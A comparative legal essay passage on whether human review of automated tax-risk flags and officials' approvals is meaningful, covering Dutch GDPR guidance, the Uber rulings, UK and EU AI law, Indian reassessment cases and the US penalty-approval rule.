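The state advocate, the firm Pels Rijcken, had been more pessimistic in March 2024. It thought that using a profile to select someone for extra checks was probably a solely automated decision in itself, with a significant effect on that person. On this view, even a careful reviewer comes too late, because the software has already selected the person. Çapkurt describes the alarm this caused in the cabinet. No Dutch statute specifically authorised such selection, so every public body that used it would have been acting unlawfully.

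The AP agreed that selection counts as a decision, because the Court of Justice reads that word broadly, but it did not think selection normally has a significant effect. It considered answering extra questions or waiting longer for an assessment an ordinary part of filing a return. It also did not think a person is significantly affected merely because a genuine error is more likely to come to light.

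The AP would judge repeated or lasting effects differently. For example, a flag in one year might lead to more flags in later years, or the Belastingdienst might automatically share a risk label with other agencies. In *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a later letter, the AP gives the example of chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes, whose large deductions for care costs could trigger the same rule every year.

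The AP's position is reasonable for a request to send in one receipt. It is harder to accept for a full examination of a sole trader's books, which the AP also considers insignificant in normal cases. Such an audit can take days and require an accountant, so the state advocate's view seems to fit it better.

Dutch lawyers still disagree. *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues, 2025) summarises an article by Zwenne, Voorn and Zamani, who think the AP is ambivalent. They see more support in the case law for treating selection itself as a prohibited decision whenever it significantly affects somebody. The state advocate had also acknowledged that the courts had not yet settled the terms of Article 22. The cabinet nonetheless adopted the AP's advice in December 2024, which meant it did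 not have to legislate.

### What the official has to understand

The AP requires the official to know how the selection process works and how it shapes the final decision. In its discussion of tax returns, it says a manual check does not count if the official is unfamiliar with the "precise" working of the rule.

Çapkurt thinks this misses the point, because Article 22 concerns what a decision is based on and sets no requirement for what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who takes other factors into account has not relied solely on a profile. According to Drouen and colleagues, the AP replied that it had never meant its advice to be an analysis of Article 22 alone.

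Çapkurt is right that knowledge and influence are different. An official who receives a flagged return with no explanation, goes through every line and finds no error has done a real check, even without knowing why the software chose the return. Another official may know the software's rule by heart and still approve every flag. But complete re-examination takes a lot of staff time, and an official with only a few minutes can hardly test an assumption without knowing what it was. The AP's requirement therefore makes practical sense for the quick checks that tax authorities mostly rely on.

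The AP has since relaxed the wording. By August 2025 it required officials to understand "at least in outline" how a tool produces its flags. This is more realistic, since some of the Belastingdienst's tools contain more than a hundred rules.

Two Dutch systems for checking benefit claims show how much the instructions to reviewers can matter. In 2023 Amsterdam tested an algorithm called the Slimme Check ("smart check") on 1,582 welfare applications, and it marked 408 for investigation. Staff worked through a six-question checklist for each one before deciding whether to pass it to an enforcement specialist. Çapkurt thinks Article 22 probably did not apply, because the staff could reach their own conclusion. The city later abandoned the algorithm because it could not rule out bias.

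Until 2020, the national benefits office, then part of the Belastingdienst, used a risk model that sent high-scoring claims to a special team. The team knew the claims were high-risk but not why. Officials later told the accountancy firm PwC that they had requested evidence as their instructions required, and had perhaps searched it more carefully for something to confirm the score. A reviewer who knows only that someone is under suspicion has nothing specific to rule out, and so may keep searching even after finding an innocent explanation.

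Even so, Çapkurt could not establish whether the benefits office had breached Article 22. Officials always made the final decision on a claim, and the surviving records do not show how much weight they gave the scores.

The same uncertainty affects the Belastingdienst's current tools. The AP asked about them in March 2025 and counted more than 100, the oldest dating from the mid-1990s. The Belastingdienst said that a person intervenes in more than three-quarters of them and that almost 15% involve no human intervention. It did not know about the rest. These answers show only that officials are involved, so the AP told the Belastingdienst to find out whether their involvement is meaningful.

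For more than half of the tools, the selection criteria rested on general experience or had no recorded basis. This makes the AP's knowledge requirement difficult to meet, because an official cannot learn why a rule exists if nobody recorded the reason.

On 1 December 2025, the Belastingdienst submitted a plan for testing its tools, and the AP responded on 23 February 2026 in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026). According to the AP's annex, the plan covers all the selection tools the Belastingdienst uses.

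Drouen and colleagues held group discussions with eleven other public bodies, many of which saw no connection between a flag and the way an official then handled the case. The researchers did not test this in practice, but the experience of the benefits office is a good reason to do so.

### Uber's two reviewers

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued three judgments about the taxi apps Uber and Ola. In one of them, it had to decide whether Uber's human review was real. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that staff on a specialist risk team in Kraków had investigated each case, and that two of them had to agree before an account could be closed. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

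The Court of Appeal, however, held that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than a symbolic act. An important piece of evidence was that nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers to hear their side before closing the accounts. Uber could describe a procedure with two reviewers, but it had not shown what those reviewers contributed in these drivers' cases.

The finding of symbolic review concerned these closures. The Ola judgment is more useful on what counts as a significant effect. The AP cites it and a second Uber judgment in its tax advice, because the automated decisions affected how much work drivers received, or involved serious accusations that could cost them their taxi licences. The court also considered that such decisions were repeated, each with financial consequences. The AP drew on this in warning the Belastingdienst about taxpayers the software selects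 year after year.

The Uber case is a warning to tax authorities against relying on the design of a procedure. A second signature adds little if both reviewers look at the same screen and neither contacts the person concerned. In a May 2026 checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends that at least two people independently check decisions with legal effects (EDPS, 2026). It also advises institutions to record how often the reviewers agree and to have a formal way of resolving disagreements, including those between a person and a system that reports high confidence. Uber's case would have been stronger if it had been able to show that its two reviewers sometimes disagreed.

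A tax authority has an advantage over Uber because some of its flags concern facts that an official can verify without speaking to anybody, such as whether an employer reported a higher salary than the employee did. The more a flag depends on the taxpayer's intentions or personal circumstances, the harder it is to defend a review in which the taxpayer had no say.

### The Dutch guidance of July 2025

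The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025, after a public consultation. The guidance is a practical aid with four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. The AP stated in the draft that it was not a checklist. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that several respondents asked what legal status the guidance would have. That status matters less because the AP was already citing the guidance in its letter to the Belastingdienst two weeks after publication.

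**Human.** Reviewers must be able to consider all relevant factors, including ones the algorithm left out, and need to know enough about AI to do so, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). In one example from the AP's consultation draft, an algorithm may treat a very large amount as a sign of fraud when a person would see that somebody had misplaced a comma. In another, an address field may be empty because the person has a protected address. A reviewer who can see only the data behind the flag may be unable to spot either explanation.

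The draft also warns that an organisation's interests can limit its reviewers' freedom. In one example, a company that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. These reviewers know enough to reject the algorithm's result but have little freedom to do so. A tax authority would create the same problem if it judged reviewers by how much extra tax they raised. The AP does not assume that people are always better than software, since they have biases of their own, and more discretion gives those biases more influence.

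**Technology and design.** The screen should present information in context and should not encourage automation bias. The draft also covers the opposite problem, too much distrust of an algorithm, along with the amount and order of data on the screen and the effects of routine. The order could matter a great deal in tax work, because a reviewer who sees "high risk" before opening the return will probably read it differently from one who sees the return first.

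**Process** covers timing, workload, authority and support. The person has to intervene before the decision affects the taxpayer. The AP told the Belastingdienst that offering human intervention after the decision could not justify profiling. It also warned that time pressure or a confusing system could leave a decision solely automated, even if an official had formally handled it.

Reviewers must also be able to use their authority in practice. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* describes how Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories between 2014 and 2019. Advisers had the formal power to change a category, but heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from using it effectively.

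**Governance.** The organisation should write down its policy, train its reviewers and keep monitoring their work, including how often they override the system. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025) reports that the draft also suggested testing reviewers with deliberate errors. For a tax authority, this could mean adding a few obviously false flags to a reviewer's queue. The results would be more direct evidence than a training certificate, because they would show whether reviewers notice mistakes during normal work.

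### The United Kingdom's version

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The main provisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

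The wording brings British law close to how European regulators had already interpreted "solely". The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, uses similar criteria in its guidance on AI, which predates the Act. Reviewers need the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They should weigh up the recommendation, look at all the available data and consider additional factors, rather than apply it routinely. By these standards, an official who approves flags in bulk is not meaningfully involved in either Britain or the Netherlands.

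The EU prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies, but the new British law generally permits them, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive information such as health data. The British law also requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

Suppose HMRC imposes a penalty after an official has only clicked "approve". Under the Dutch analysis, the lack of a real check could make the decision unlawful if it was based on profiling. In Britain, the taxpayer would more often gain a right to have a person look at the case afterwards. This fits with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets HMRC issue notices by computer. The new safeguards give taxpayers some of what Nathwani wanted, but they do not apply when the original review was meaningful, so HMRC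 has a reason to describe a weak review that way.

Ministers can make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. This could give organisations certainty, but it could also allow a government to declare a light check sufficient before any court has considered it.

### Tax authorities under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 has more detailed rules on human oversight, but most tax flags fall outside them. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for several purposes listed in an annex. The list includes credit scoring of individuals and assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits, but not ordinary tax assessment.

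Law enforcement is also on the list, which raised the question of whether a system that searches for tax evasion would qualify. Under Recital 59, part of the Act's preamble, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The recital does not cover criminal investigations or exempt tax authorities from the Act as a whole. For example, an authority that also pays benefits may have a high-risk system in that part of its work.

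Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties closely resemble the AP's guidance, and a tax authority could adopt them voluntarily.

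The Act is taking effect in stages. Its bans on certain AI practices have applied to everyone, including tax authorities, since 2 February 2025. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex. Public authorities generally have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

The Act also covers only AI, and generally not software that follows rules written by people. The AP found that the Belastingdienst had used machine learning to set or weight the criteria in only a few of its selection tools. Article 22 applies to both a simple rule about first-time homeowners and a neural network, so it will remain the more important test for most European taxpayers. The main exception may be criminal tax enforcement. The Dutch fiscal investigation service, FIOD, uses some of the selection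 tools that the AP counted, and any that involve AI and serve a listed law enforcement purpose could fall under Article 14 of the Act.

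## The Indian test: did the official apply their own mind?

Indian tax law often makes the use of a power depend on the judgment of a particular official. An assessing officer, who works out how much tax a person owes, may reopen an old return only on information suggesting that some income escaped tax. For many steps, the officer also needs a superior's approval in advance. Taxpayers often argue that one of these officials never considered the case. Judges look for what they call "application of mind", meaning the official's own consideration of the material.

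An Indian taxpayer can defeat a large assessment by showing that a senior officer approved it without reading it, which a British taxpayer challenging a routine notice cannot do.

Most of the rulings concern the Income Tax Act 1961 and use its section numbers. A new Act replaced it on 1 April 2026, as Mondaq's *Tax 360* notes, so the older rulings will matter in future only where the new Act keeps the same requirements.

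### Borrowed satisfaction

Assessing officers receive much of their information through the Income Tax Department's Insight Portal, which carries reports from banks, the department's own investigators and other agencies. A process called the Risk Management Strategy then selects cases for possible reopening.

An officer who accepts this information without examining it acts on what the courts call borrowed satisfaction. The officer is supposed to be personally satisfied that there is a case for reopening the return, but has only adopted someone else's conclusion.

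Kanoi (2026), in *Reopening u/s 148 Quashed for Borrowed Satisfaction*, summarises a typical Gujarat High Court case. The portal linked a family's share sales to bogus capital gains. The family had disclosed the trades, and the department already had the contract notes, broker's ledger, bank statements and share-account records. The officer relied mainly on the portal and did not examine these records independently, so the court cancelled the notice reopening the return without having to decide whether the gains were genuine. An officer may start from another agency's information, but must weigh it against the taxpayer's own records before forming a view.

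Some flags are too vague to check. Taxmann's *HC Quashes Reassessment Based on Borrowed Satisfaction Without Live Link* describes a case in which the portal listed a taxpayer as a beneficiary of "accommodation entries", which are sham transactions that make untaxed money look legitimate. The supposed entries included long-term and short-term gains or losses and unsecured loans, so an officer would first have to work out which transaction the accusation was about. The court found no "live link" between the portal's information and the taxpayer's record, and cancelled the notice. Paliwala's *Mere 'Insight Portal' Inputs Held Insufficient to Sustain Rs. 89.28 Lakh Addition* reports that the income tax tribunal in Ahmedabad rejected a reopening based on generalised "high-risk transaction" entries for much the same reason.

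Other flags are specific but prove very little. In *Mukesh Manubhai Shah versus Assistant Commissioner of Income Tax* (2025), a bank had reported ₹187.1 million leaving Shah's account in a year and ₹187.0 million entering it. In the notice, the officer added the two figures and treated the total of ₹374 million as suspicious. Shah explained that he had borrowed to buy shares in his company and had repaid old loans with new ones, and he supplied a spreadsheet naming every lender. Someone who keeps refinancing a debt would usually have nearly equal sums going in and out. The officer acknowledged the documents but reopened the return to verify that the transactions were authentic. The Gujarat High Court cancelled the reopening because the officer had nothing beyond the bank's figures and was conducting a "roving inquiry".

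An officer can also acknowledge a taxpayer's reply without considering it. In *SRU Steels Limited versus Income Tax Officer Ward 24 1 Delhi* (2023), an officer used information from the portal to accuse a steel company of about ₹85 million in bogus trades. The company replied three days later that it had not dealt with the firms named. Five days after that, the officer issued an order that mentioned the reply but did not address its objections. The Delhi High Court sent the case back and told the officer to begin by giving the company whatever material linked it to those firms.

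### One wrong report and 1,064 cases

Vasuki Global Industrial trades in coal. In 2021 investigators for India's goods and services tax (GST) questioned its director about Varuni International, a supplier that had issued fake invoices. Vasuki paid the tax, interest and a penalty, and the investigators closed their inquiry that September.

The income tax department's investigators in Rajkot nevertheless uploaded a report to the Insight Portal describing Vasuki itself as a sham. Vasuki believed that somebody had entered its name instead of Varuni's. The Rajkot office also reasoned that if Vasuki was not genuine, all its sales were bogus, and so were its customers' purchases. In *Vasuki Global Industrial Limited vs Principal Chief Commissioner of Income Tax* (2025), the Gujarat High Court called it "shocking" that officials had drawn this conclusion from a GST return without any investigation.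 The department replied that Vasuki had ignored one summons and only partly answered another, and that the time limits for reopening the returns were close. Vasuki said it had sent the details in July 2022.

The mistake mostly harmed other people. Officers sent notices to firms that had traded with Vasuki, and suppliers stopped doing business with the company. The court ordered the department to produce figures, which can be used to follow the flags from the portal to the final assessments.

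| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Uploaded to the portal | 1,064 |
| Officer began proceedings | 133 |
| Officer dropped them before reopening the return | 50 |
| Officer reopened the return | 83 |
| Reopened on the Rajkot report alone | 51 |
| New assessment finished by April 2025 | 55 |
| Finished with no income added | 44 |

Many of the 931 cases in which nothing happened concerned a financial year that had yet to go through the next selection cycle when the department withdrew the information. The 931 cases therefore do not show that officers had examined the report and rejected it.

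In four out of five finished assessments, the officer added no income. The department put a correction on the portal in early February 2025, but even before then, 16 of the 23 completed assessments had ended with nothing added. So officers usually found nothing wrong once they went through a firm's affairs. That was a real check, but it came after the firm had been through a reassessment. The 11 firms whose officers did add income may have had something to correct, since officers had further information in 32 of the 83 reopened cases.

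An earlier check would have taken little effort. Assessing officers wrote to the Rajkot office for documents about dozens of firms, and the department said this correspondence led officers to drop 50 cases. Timing may explain part of the difference between these cases and the others, because some officers had reopened returns before anyone knew about the mistake.

Checking the portal again would not have helped them. The GST investigators confirmed in writing on 16 March 2024 that they had closed their limited inquiry into Vasuki. Senior tax officials circulated the letter within days, yet the false report stayed uncorrected on the portal for almost eleven months. The department blamed staff transfers for part of the delay.

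A person, not software, wrote the false report in *Vasuki*. The department's systems then distributed it to officers across the country, who had little reason to doubt an official source. A software error could spread the same way.

### Must the officer check before writing to the taxpayer?

In Vasuki's case, the Gujarat High Court held that an assessing officer must verify information on the portal before sending even the first notice, under section 148A(1). This notice sets out the information and asks the taxpayer why the return should not be reopened. The department had already corrected the portal, as Vasuki had asked, and the court disposed of the petition without cancelling any reopening. It expressed "a ray of hope" that officers would not act on unverified information again. Two months later, in Shah's case, the same court called the duty to verify settled and relied on it to cancel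 a notice.

Whether officers must verify information before issuing a reassessment notice was not settled. Until 1 September 2024, when Parliament removed it, section 148A began with a separate step in which the officer could make an enquiry, "if required", with a superior's approval. The High Court acknowledged the change but still expected officers to verify the information and, where necessary, make an enquiry with approval. The Revenue, as Indian courts call the tax department, appealed on the ground that the judges had restored a requirement Parliament had deliberately deleted. Priya reports in *Supreme Court to Examine Whether Verification is Required Before Issuing Reassessment Notice* that the Supreme Court agreed on 8 April 2026 to examine the point.

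The Revenue seems to have the better argument on the wording alone. An officer needs only information that "suggests" untaxed income, and must then hear the taxpayer. The hearing is one way to verify the flag, and often the quickest, because the taxpayer has the papers.

It works badly for a flag like the one in *Vasuki*, though. A firm that had bought coal could produce its own invoices, but it could not have known that GST investigators had closed their file on the seller. The evidence against the flag was in another government office, and the assessing officer was much better placed to ask for it. The Supreme Court could accept the Revenue's reading of section 148A and still expect officers to make that sort of enquiry after the taxpayer has replied and before they decide to reopen a return.

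### Forty-three approvals in one day

The second group of cases concerns the superior who approves an officer's work. After tax officials search a home or business, the assessing officer often reassesses several years together. Section 153D requires an officer below the rank of Joint Commissioner to get a Joint Commissioner's approval for "each assessment year" before issuing these assessments.

In November 2016 officials searched premises belonging to the Nayyar group, including Shiv Kumar Nayyar's home. For the assessment year 2015–16 Nayyar declared income of about ₹1.85 million, but the assessing officer put it at almost ₹52 million. On 30 December 2018 the officer sent draft assessments to an Additional Commissioner, who approved them the same day with a single letter covering seven years. An information request later revealed that the Additional Commissioner had approved 43 cases that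 day.

The tribunal held that the approval was mechanical and the assessment illegal. The Delhi High Court dismissed the Revenue's appeal in *Pr. Commissioner of Income Tax -15 versus Shiv Kumar Nayyar* (2024). The judges relied on the 43 approvals and the use of one approval for all seven years. They also found no mention in the letter that the Additional Commissioner had read the drafts, let alone thought about them independently. Their order dates the approval 30 December 2018 where it quotes the tribunal and 30 December 2020 elsewhere. The 2018 date must be right, because the officer issued the final assessment that day.

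A "case" here means one taxpayer's assessment for one year. Nayyar and another taxpayer, Neetu Nayyar, accounted for 14 of the 43 cases, so the Additional Commissioner would have had somewhat less to read than if all 43 had involved unrelated people. That does not answer the legal objection, because the Allahabad High Court had already held in *Sapna Gupta* (2022) that the superior must consider each year and each taxpayer separately.

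Several other cases show the same pattern. Some appear in *Rajesh Kumar Gupta vs. ACIT, Central Circle-14* (2025), an Income Tax Appellate Tribunal (ITAT) decision that quotes earlier rulings at length.

| Case | Approved in one day | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *Sapna Gupta*, Allahabad High Court | 85 | The court thought it "humanly impossible" to study so many records |
| *Rajesh Kumar Gupta*, Delhi tribunal | 69 | One order approved them all |
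| *Shiv Kumar Nayyar*, Delhi High Court | 43 | One approval for seven years, with no mention of reading the drafts |
| *Mysore Finlease*, Delhi tribunal | 40 | Drafts for ten taxpayers arrived that day |
| *Subodh Aggarwal*, Allahabad High Court | 38 | It was the last day for finishing the assessments |

The last four sets of approvals all date from 29, 30 or 31 December. The superiors received dozens of drafts just before the time limit expired, and reading them carefully could have meant missing the deadline and losing the tax. They may have been no lazier than other officials. Anyone in that position would find it hard to refuse approval, even with the authority to do so.

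### What an approval has to show

The Orissa High Court set out a minimum standard in *Serajuddin* (2023). An Additional Commissioner had approved seven years of draft assessments for one business, writing only that the drafts "are hereby approved". The court found the approval invalid even though the number of drafts was modest.

The Orissa judges wanted some indication that the superior had examined the drafts and found that they met the law's requirements. Elaborate reasons were unnecessary, but a word like "seen" or "approved" was not enough. The judges also relied on the department's own office manual, under which assessing officers are to submit drafts "well in time", approval must be in writing, and the final assessment must mention that approval. The officer in *Serajuddin* had submitted the drafts two days before the deadline, and the final assessments did not mention the approval.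 The Supreme Court dismissed the Revenue's petition against the ruling in November 2023.

A department can easily meet a minimum of this kind on paper by adding a sentence about reading the drafts to its template. The Bombay High Court considered a similar case in 2025. ABCAUS's *Over 30 approvals u/s 153D granted within minutes amounted to total non-application* (2025) reports that the approvals were identically worded, and that each said the Additional Commissioner had acted on "perusal of records". The court was unconvinced, noting that the wording did not mention reading the drafts, and it had stronger evidence that nobody had read them.

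In several of the cases, the assessing officer sent the proposal at 5:02 p.m. and received approval the same day. The drafts contained the number and date of an approval that the Additional Commissioner had not yet given. Some drafts applied a higher tax rate to years before Parliament had enacted that rate, and one assessed a company for a year in which it did not yet exist.

These errors are better evidence than the speed. A fast reader might read a short draft in minutes, but anyone checking the law and the basic facts should have noticed that the taxpayer did not exist yet. The Dutch regulator's draft guidance suggested testing reviewers with deliberate errors, and the Bombay assessing officers' accidental errors served as a similar test of their superior.

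The approval numbers are harder to interpret. The Bombay High Court took them to mean that the outcome was already decided or that the officials saw approval as a trivial formality. An office might conceivably reserve numbers in advance to save time, and a superior could still refuse a draft that carried one. Given the errors, though, the court's reading is much more likely.

### The Revenue's answers

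The Revenue's best answer is that a superior may know a case long before the draft arrives. Its representative told the tribunal in *Mysore Finlease* that, in the offices that handle searches, the Joint Commissioner receives the investigators' report at the start, studies the seized documents, helps the assessing officer to draft questions, and discusses the taxpayer's replies. A superior who has done all this can easily approve the draft on the same day. The Revenue made a similar argument about Nayyar.

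The tribunal answered that nothing in the Act provides for this involvement, and that the superior must in any event reach a view independently of the investigators and the assessing officer. The first point is weak, because a person who has spent months on a file knows what is in it, whether or not the Act provides for their involvement. The second is stronger, because people seldom find the flaws in their own work, so someone who helped build the case against a taxpayer is poorly placed to check it independently.

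The Bombay judges asked a more practical question: even if the two officials had discussed the cases regularly, as the tribunal partly accepted, how had so many glaring mistakes gone uncorrected? A superior with clean drafts and dated meeting notes would have a much better argument than any of these officials had.

The Revenue also argued in *Mysore Finlease* that section 153D requires an approval and does not mention application of mind, a phrase judges had added. The tribunal replied that the approval would then serve no purpose. That seems right, because Parliament could have let the assessing officer act alone if it had wanted only one opinion.

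The Revenue has largely won on written reasons. *Serajuddin* confirms that a superior need not write a reasoned judgment, and a short note showing that somebody read the draft may be enough.

The courts may also be less united than the section 153D cases suggest. In Nayyar's case the Delhi High Court found no substantial question of law. But on 25 September 2026, in *Principal Commissioner Of Income Tax vs Rungta Irrigation Limited* (2026), the Calcutta High Court admitted an appeal in which the Revenue argues that the tribunal was wrong to call an approval mechanical. That approval came under section 151, which governs the reopening of returns. Admitting the appeal means only that the judges think the argument deserves a hearing, not that they agree with it.

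### From drafted assessments to machine flags

In all the section 153D cases, a person had written the assessment. An assessing officer was supposed to have gone through the seized documents, questioned the taxpayer and drawn conclusions before the superior considered the matter. A reviewer who checks a software flag is often the first official to consider it. If a superior may not approve a colleague's work without examining it, it is hard to see why a reviewer should be allowed to do so with a flag that no official has studied.

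However, how many cases an official can properly review in a day depends on the kind of case. The tribunal expects a superior to look at the seized documents, the officer's questions and the taxpayer's replies, and nobody can do that for 43 drafts in a day. A French official looking at aerial photographs could give 43 pool flags proper attention in a morning. A court would have to establish what a proper review of that kind of flag involves before calling a pace impossible.

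The Bombay evidence transfers much better to automated flags, because the same failures can occur whether a person or a program produced the draft. A tax office's software might fill in the reviewer's reasons automatically, or prepare the demand before the reviewer has opened the flag. Reviewers might approve flags that contain plain impossibilities, such as income for a year before a company existed.

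Section 153D applies only to assessments after a search, so it does not help a taxpayer whose ordinary return the software has flagged. Section 151 is more useful because it requires a superior's approval before an officer reopens a return, including when the case began on the Insight Portal. The Supreme Court held in *Rajeev Bansal* (2024) that this approval is meant to protect people from mechanical reopening by adding a second check by a higher authority. Kapasi, Nayak and Doshi (2025) complain in *Mechanical Approval by the Sanctioning Authority under Section 151* that superiors routinely approve what officers send them. If they are right, a flag can pass two officials without either testing it, as the Dutch court suspected had happened with Uber's two reviewers.

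Section 151 also specifies who must approve a reopening notice, and the courts enforce this strictly. Mint's *Income Tax* reports that on 27 October 2026 the Delhi High Court cancelled a notice because a Principal Commissioner had approved it when the age of the case required a Principal Chief Commissioner. The judges did not need to ask how carefully the Principal Commissioner had read the file. A taxpayer can prove that the wrong official approved a notice much more easily than that the right one was careless, because the proof requires only a date and a job title.

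### Digital signatures

Taxpayers have had mixed results when they objected that a notice or order was unsigned, rather than that the official had not thought about the case. On 30 September 2026 three judges of the Telangana High Court dismissed more than 500 petitions by merchants against GST notices and orders that showed no digital signature. About ₹15 billion in state tax was at stake, according to The Siasat Daily's *500 petitions fail as HC rules unsigned GST notices are valid*. Two judges of the same court had accepted the objection in an earlier group of 160 petitions. The state replied that an officer can issue a notice only after logging in with a personal digital key, and that outdated software may fail to display the signature.

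The court held that the summary forms for GST notices and orders do not need a visible digital signature if the officer has authenticated them electronically, but are invalid without a document or reference number (Legal 500, 2026, in *Customs And GST Alert*). The Andhra Pradesh High Court had reached a compatible result in February, when it upheld a GST order whose paper copy lacked a document number because the portal had generated a reference number for it (Yadav, 2026, in *HC upholds GST order despite missing document number on physical copy*).

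Income tax notices can be treated more strictly. On 6 January 2026 the Bombay High Court held that a reopening notice with neither a handwritten nor a digital signature was void, according to *Legal Decision Updates*, a digest from the Indian accountants' institute (ICAI). But Parliament has also excused some defects of form in income tax orders. Yadav reports that a new section 292BA validates orders going back to October 2019 despite mistakes with the document number, as long as the department had properly generated one. British ministers took the same retrospective approach to computer-issued notices.

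A signature can also show when an official acted. The Calcutta High Court upheld a GST order that an officer signed on 30 April 2024, the last permitted day, although it reached the portal on 1 May. Aurtus Consulting's *Calcutta High Court Distinguishes Between 'issuance' And 'service' Of Orders* explains that the deadline applied to issuing the order, which the officer had done by signing it.

These rulings establish where a document came from and when, but they are much weaker evidence of what the officer decided. In *Kapil Raj Anand vs Gst Officer, Ward 109, Delhi* (2026), for example, a digitally signed order recorded that the tax office had dropped its case, but the unsigned annex demanded tax on one of four issues. The tax office blamed the mismatch on an incorrect selection in the GST portal. Like the Australian letter to Joseph Pintarich, the signed order apparently announced something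 the official had not meant.

### The October 2026 circular on AI

On 26 October 2026 the Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs, which oversees GST, published circulars for its officers. Mint reports that the circulars require human oversight when officers use AI or other technological tools in deciding cases. Information from an AI tool must be "independently verified for accuracy before reliance or incorporation into the adjudication order".

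Several of the other instructions address problems also seen in the income tax cases. Business Standard reports that an officer must now explain why each submission succeeds or fails, instead of writing only "reply has been considered". This rule would have addressed the problem with the order against SRU Steels, had it been a GST case. Officers also cannot treat a mismatch as proof of fraud, and the notice must set out specific evidence that the taxpayer meant to evade tax.

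The board has therefore accepted for GST something close to what the Revenue is resisting in the Supreme Court for income tax, but the two duties apply at different stages. The Gujarat judges wanted verification before the first notice, while the passage on AI concerns the final order. A GST officer could apparently still send an ordinary notice, without an allegation of fraud, based on a mismatch found by software, and check the software's work only after the taxpayer replies.

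A circular may help taxpayers in court even though it is not a statute. In *Serajuddin* the Orissa judges treated the income tax department's manual as binding on its officials, and quoted a Supreme Court ruling that the Revenue cannot argue against its own board's circulars. If courts take the same view of the AI instruction, a taxpayer could challenge a GST order because the officer had copied in a tool's output unchecked. Proving this would be harder, because an officer can add a line about independent verification to every order, as the Additional Commissioner in the Bombay case added a line about perusing the records to every approval.

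## What a signature proves

Indian judges have counted how many drafts a senior officer approved in a day and concluded that nobody could have read them all. American judges usually refuse to examine how thoroughly an official reviewed a case. If the right supervisor approved a tax penalty in writing and on time, the US Tax Court does not ask how carefully that supervisor read the file.

### The presumption of regularity

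Courts in many countries assume that officials have done their duty until someone shows otherwise, a rule called the presumption of regularity. A judge who sees a signed approval therefore assumes that the signatory held the right post and did what it required. A taxpayer who disagrees has to bring evidence.

Most officials follow the rules most of the time, so the assumption is usually right. It also saves a lot of work, because a tax authority that sends out millions of notices cannot produce a witness for each one. And it keeps judges from taking over the department's work by questioning officials about every decision. But the assumption is hard to challenge, because the authority holds nearly all the evidence that could prove it wrong.

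In the United States, when the IRS concludes that somebody owes more tax, it normally sends a notice of deficiency, and the taxpayer then has 90 days to go to the Tax Court. According to The Tax Adviser, an American accountancy journal, the court ordinarily presumes that the IRS considered that particular taxpayer, unless the notice contains a sign that it did not.

For most penalties, Congress wanted more than a presumption. It asked for written proof that a second person had agreed.

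### Why Congress wanted a supervisor's approval

Congress added section 6751(b) to the Internal Revenue Code in 1998 to stop agents from using penalties as a bargaining chip. Stefan Tucker of the American Bar Association had testified at the Senate hearings that the IRS often threatened penalties if a taxpayer did not settle. Under the section, the "immediate supervisor" of the employee who first determined a penalty must have "personally approved" it in writing before the IRS can assess it, which means formally recording it as a debt.

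A supervisor who signs without reading does little to prevent an unjustified threat. Requiring the signature may still do some good, since an agent might hesitate to threaten a penalty that a supervisor could refuse to support.

vLex's *Litigating IRS Penalty Approval* recounts that for years few taxpayers questioned whether the IRS was complying with the requirement that a supervisor approve penalties. That changed with the case of Chai, an architect who also earned money by signing documents for a promoter of tax shelters. The IRS taxed a $2 million payment that he had not reported and added a 20% penalty. Chai argued only after the trial that the IRS had never shown a supervisor's approval, and the Tax Court refused to consider the argument because he had raised it so late.

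In *Chai v. Commissioner* (2017), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld the tax but reversed the Tax Court on the penalty. The IRS had argued that the penalty was automatic and so needed no approval. The judges pointed out that the notice contained an employee's reasons for thinking Chai had no good excuse, so a person had evidently decided to penalise him.

The Second Circuit also had to decide when a supervisor must approve a penalty. In *Graev* (2016), a majority of the Tax Court had allowed approval at any time before assessment, which can come after the trial. The Second Circuit thought this would let an agent threaten a taxpayer with an unapproved penalty throughout negotiations. It agreed with the Tax Court's dissenters that approval would add nothing once a court had ruled. The IRS must now show that the supervisor approved the penalty by the date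 of the notice of deficiency, or of the court filing that first asks for the penalty. The National Law Review reports that the Tax Court then vacated *Graev*.

After *Chai*, at least when the taxpayer is an individual, the IRS has to produce the approval document and can no longer rely on a presumption that it exists. Once the IRS produces it, the courts presume nearly everything else about the approval.

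### What counts as approval

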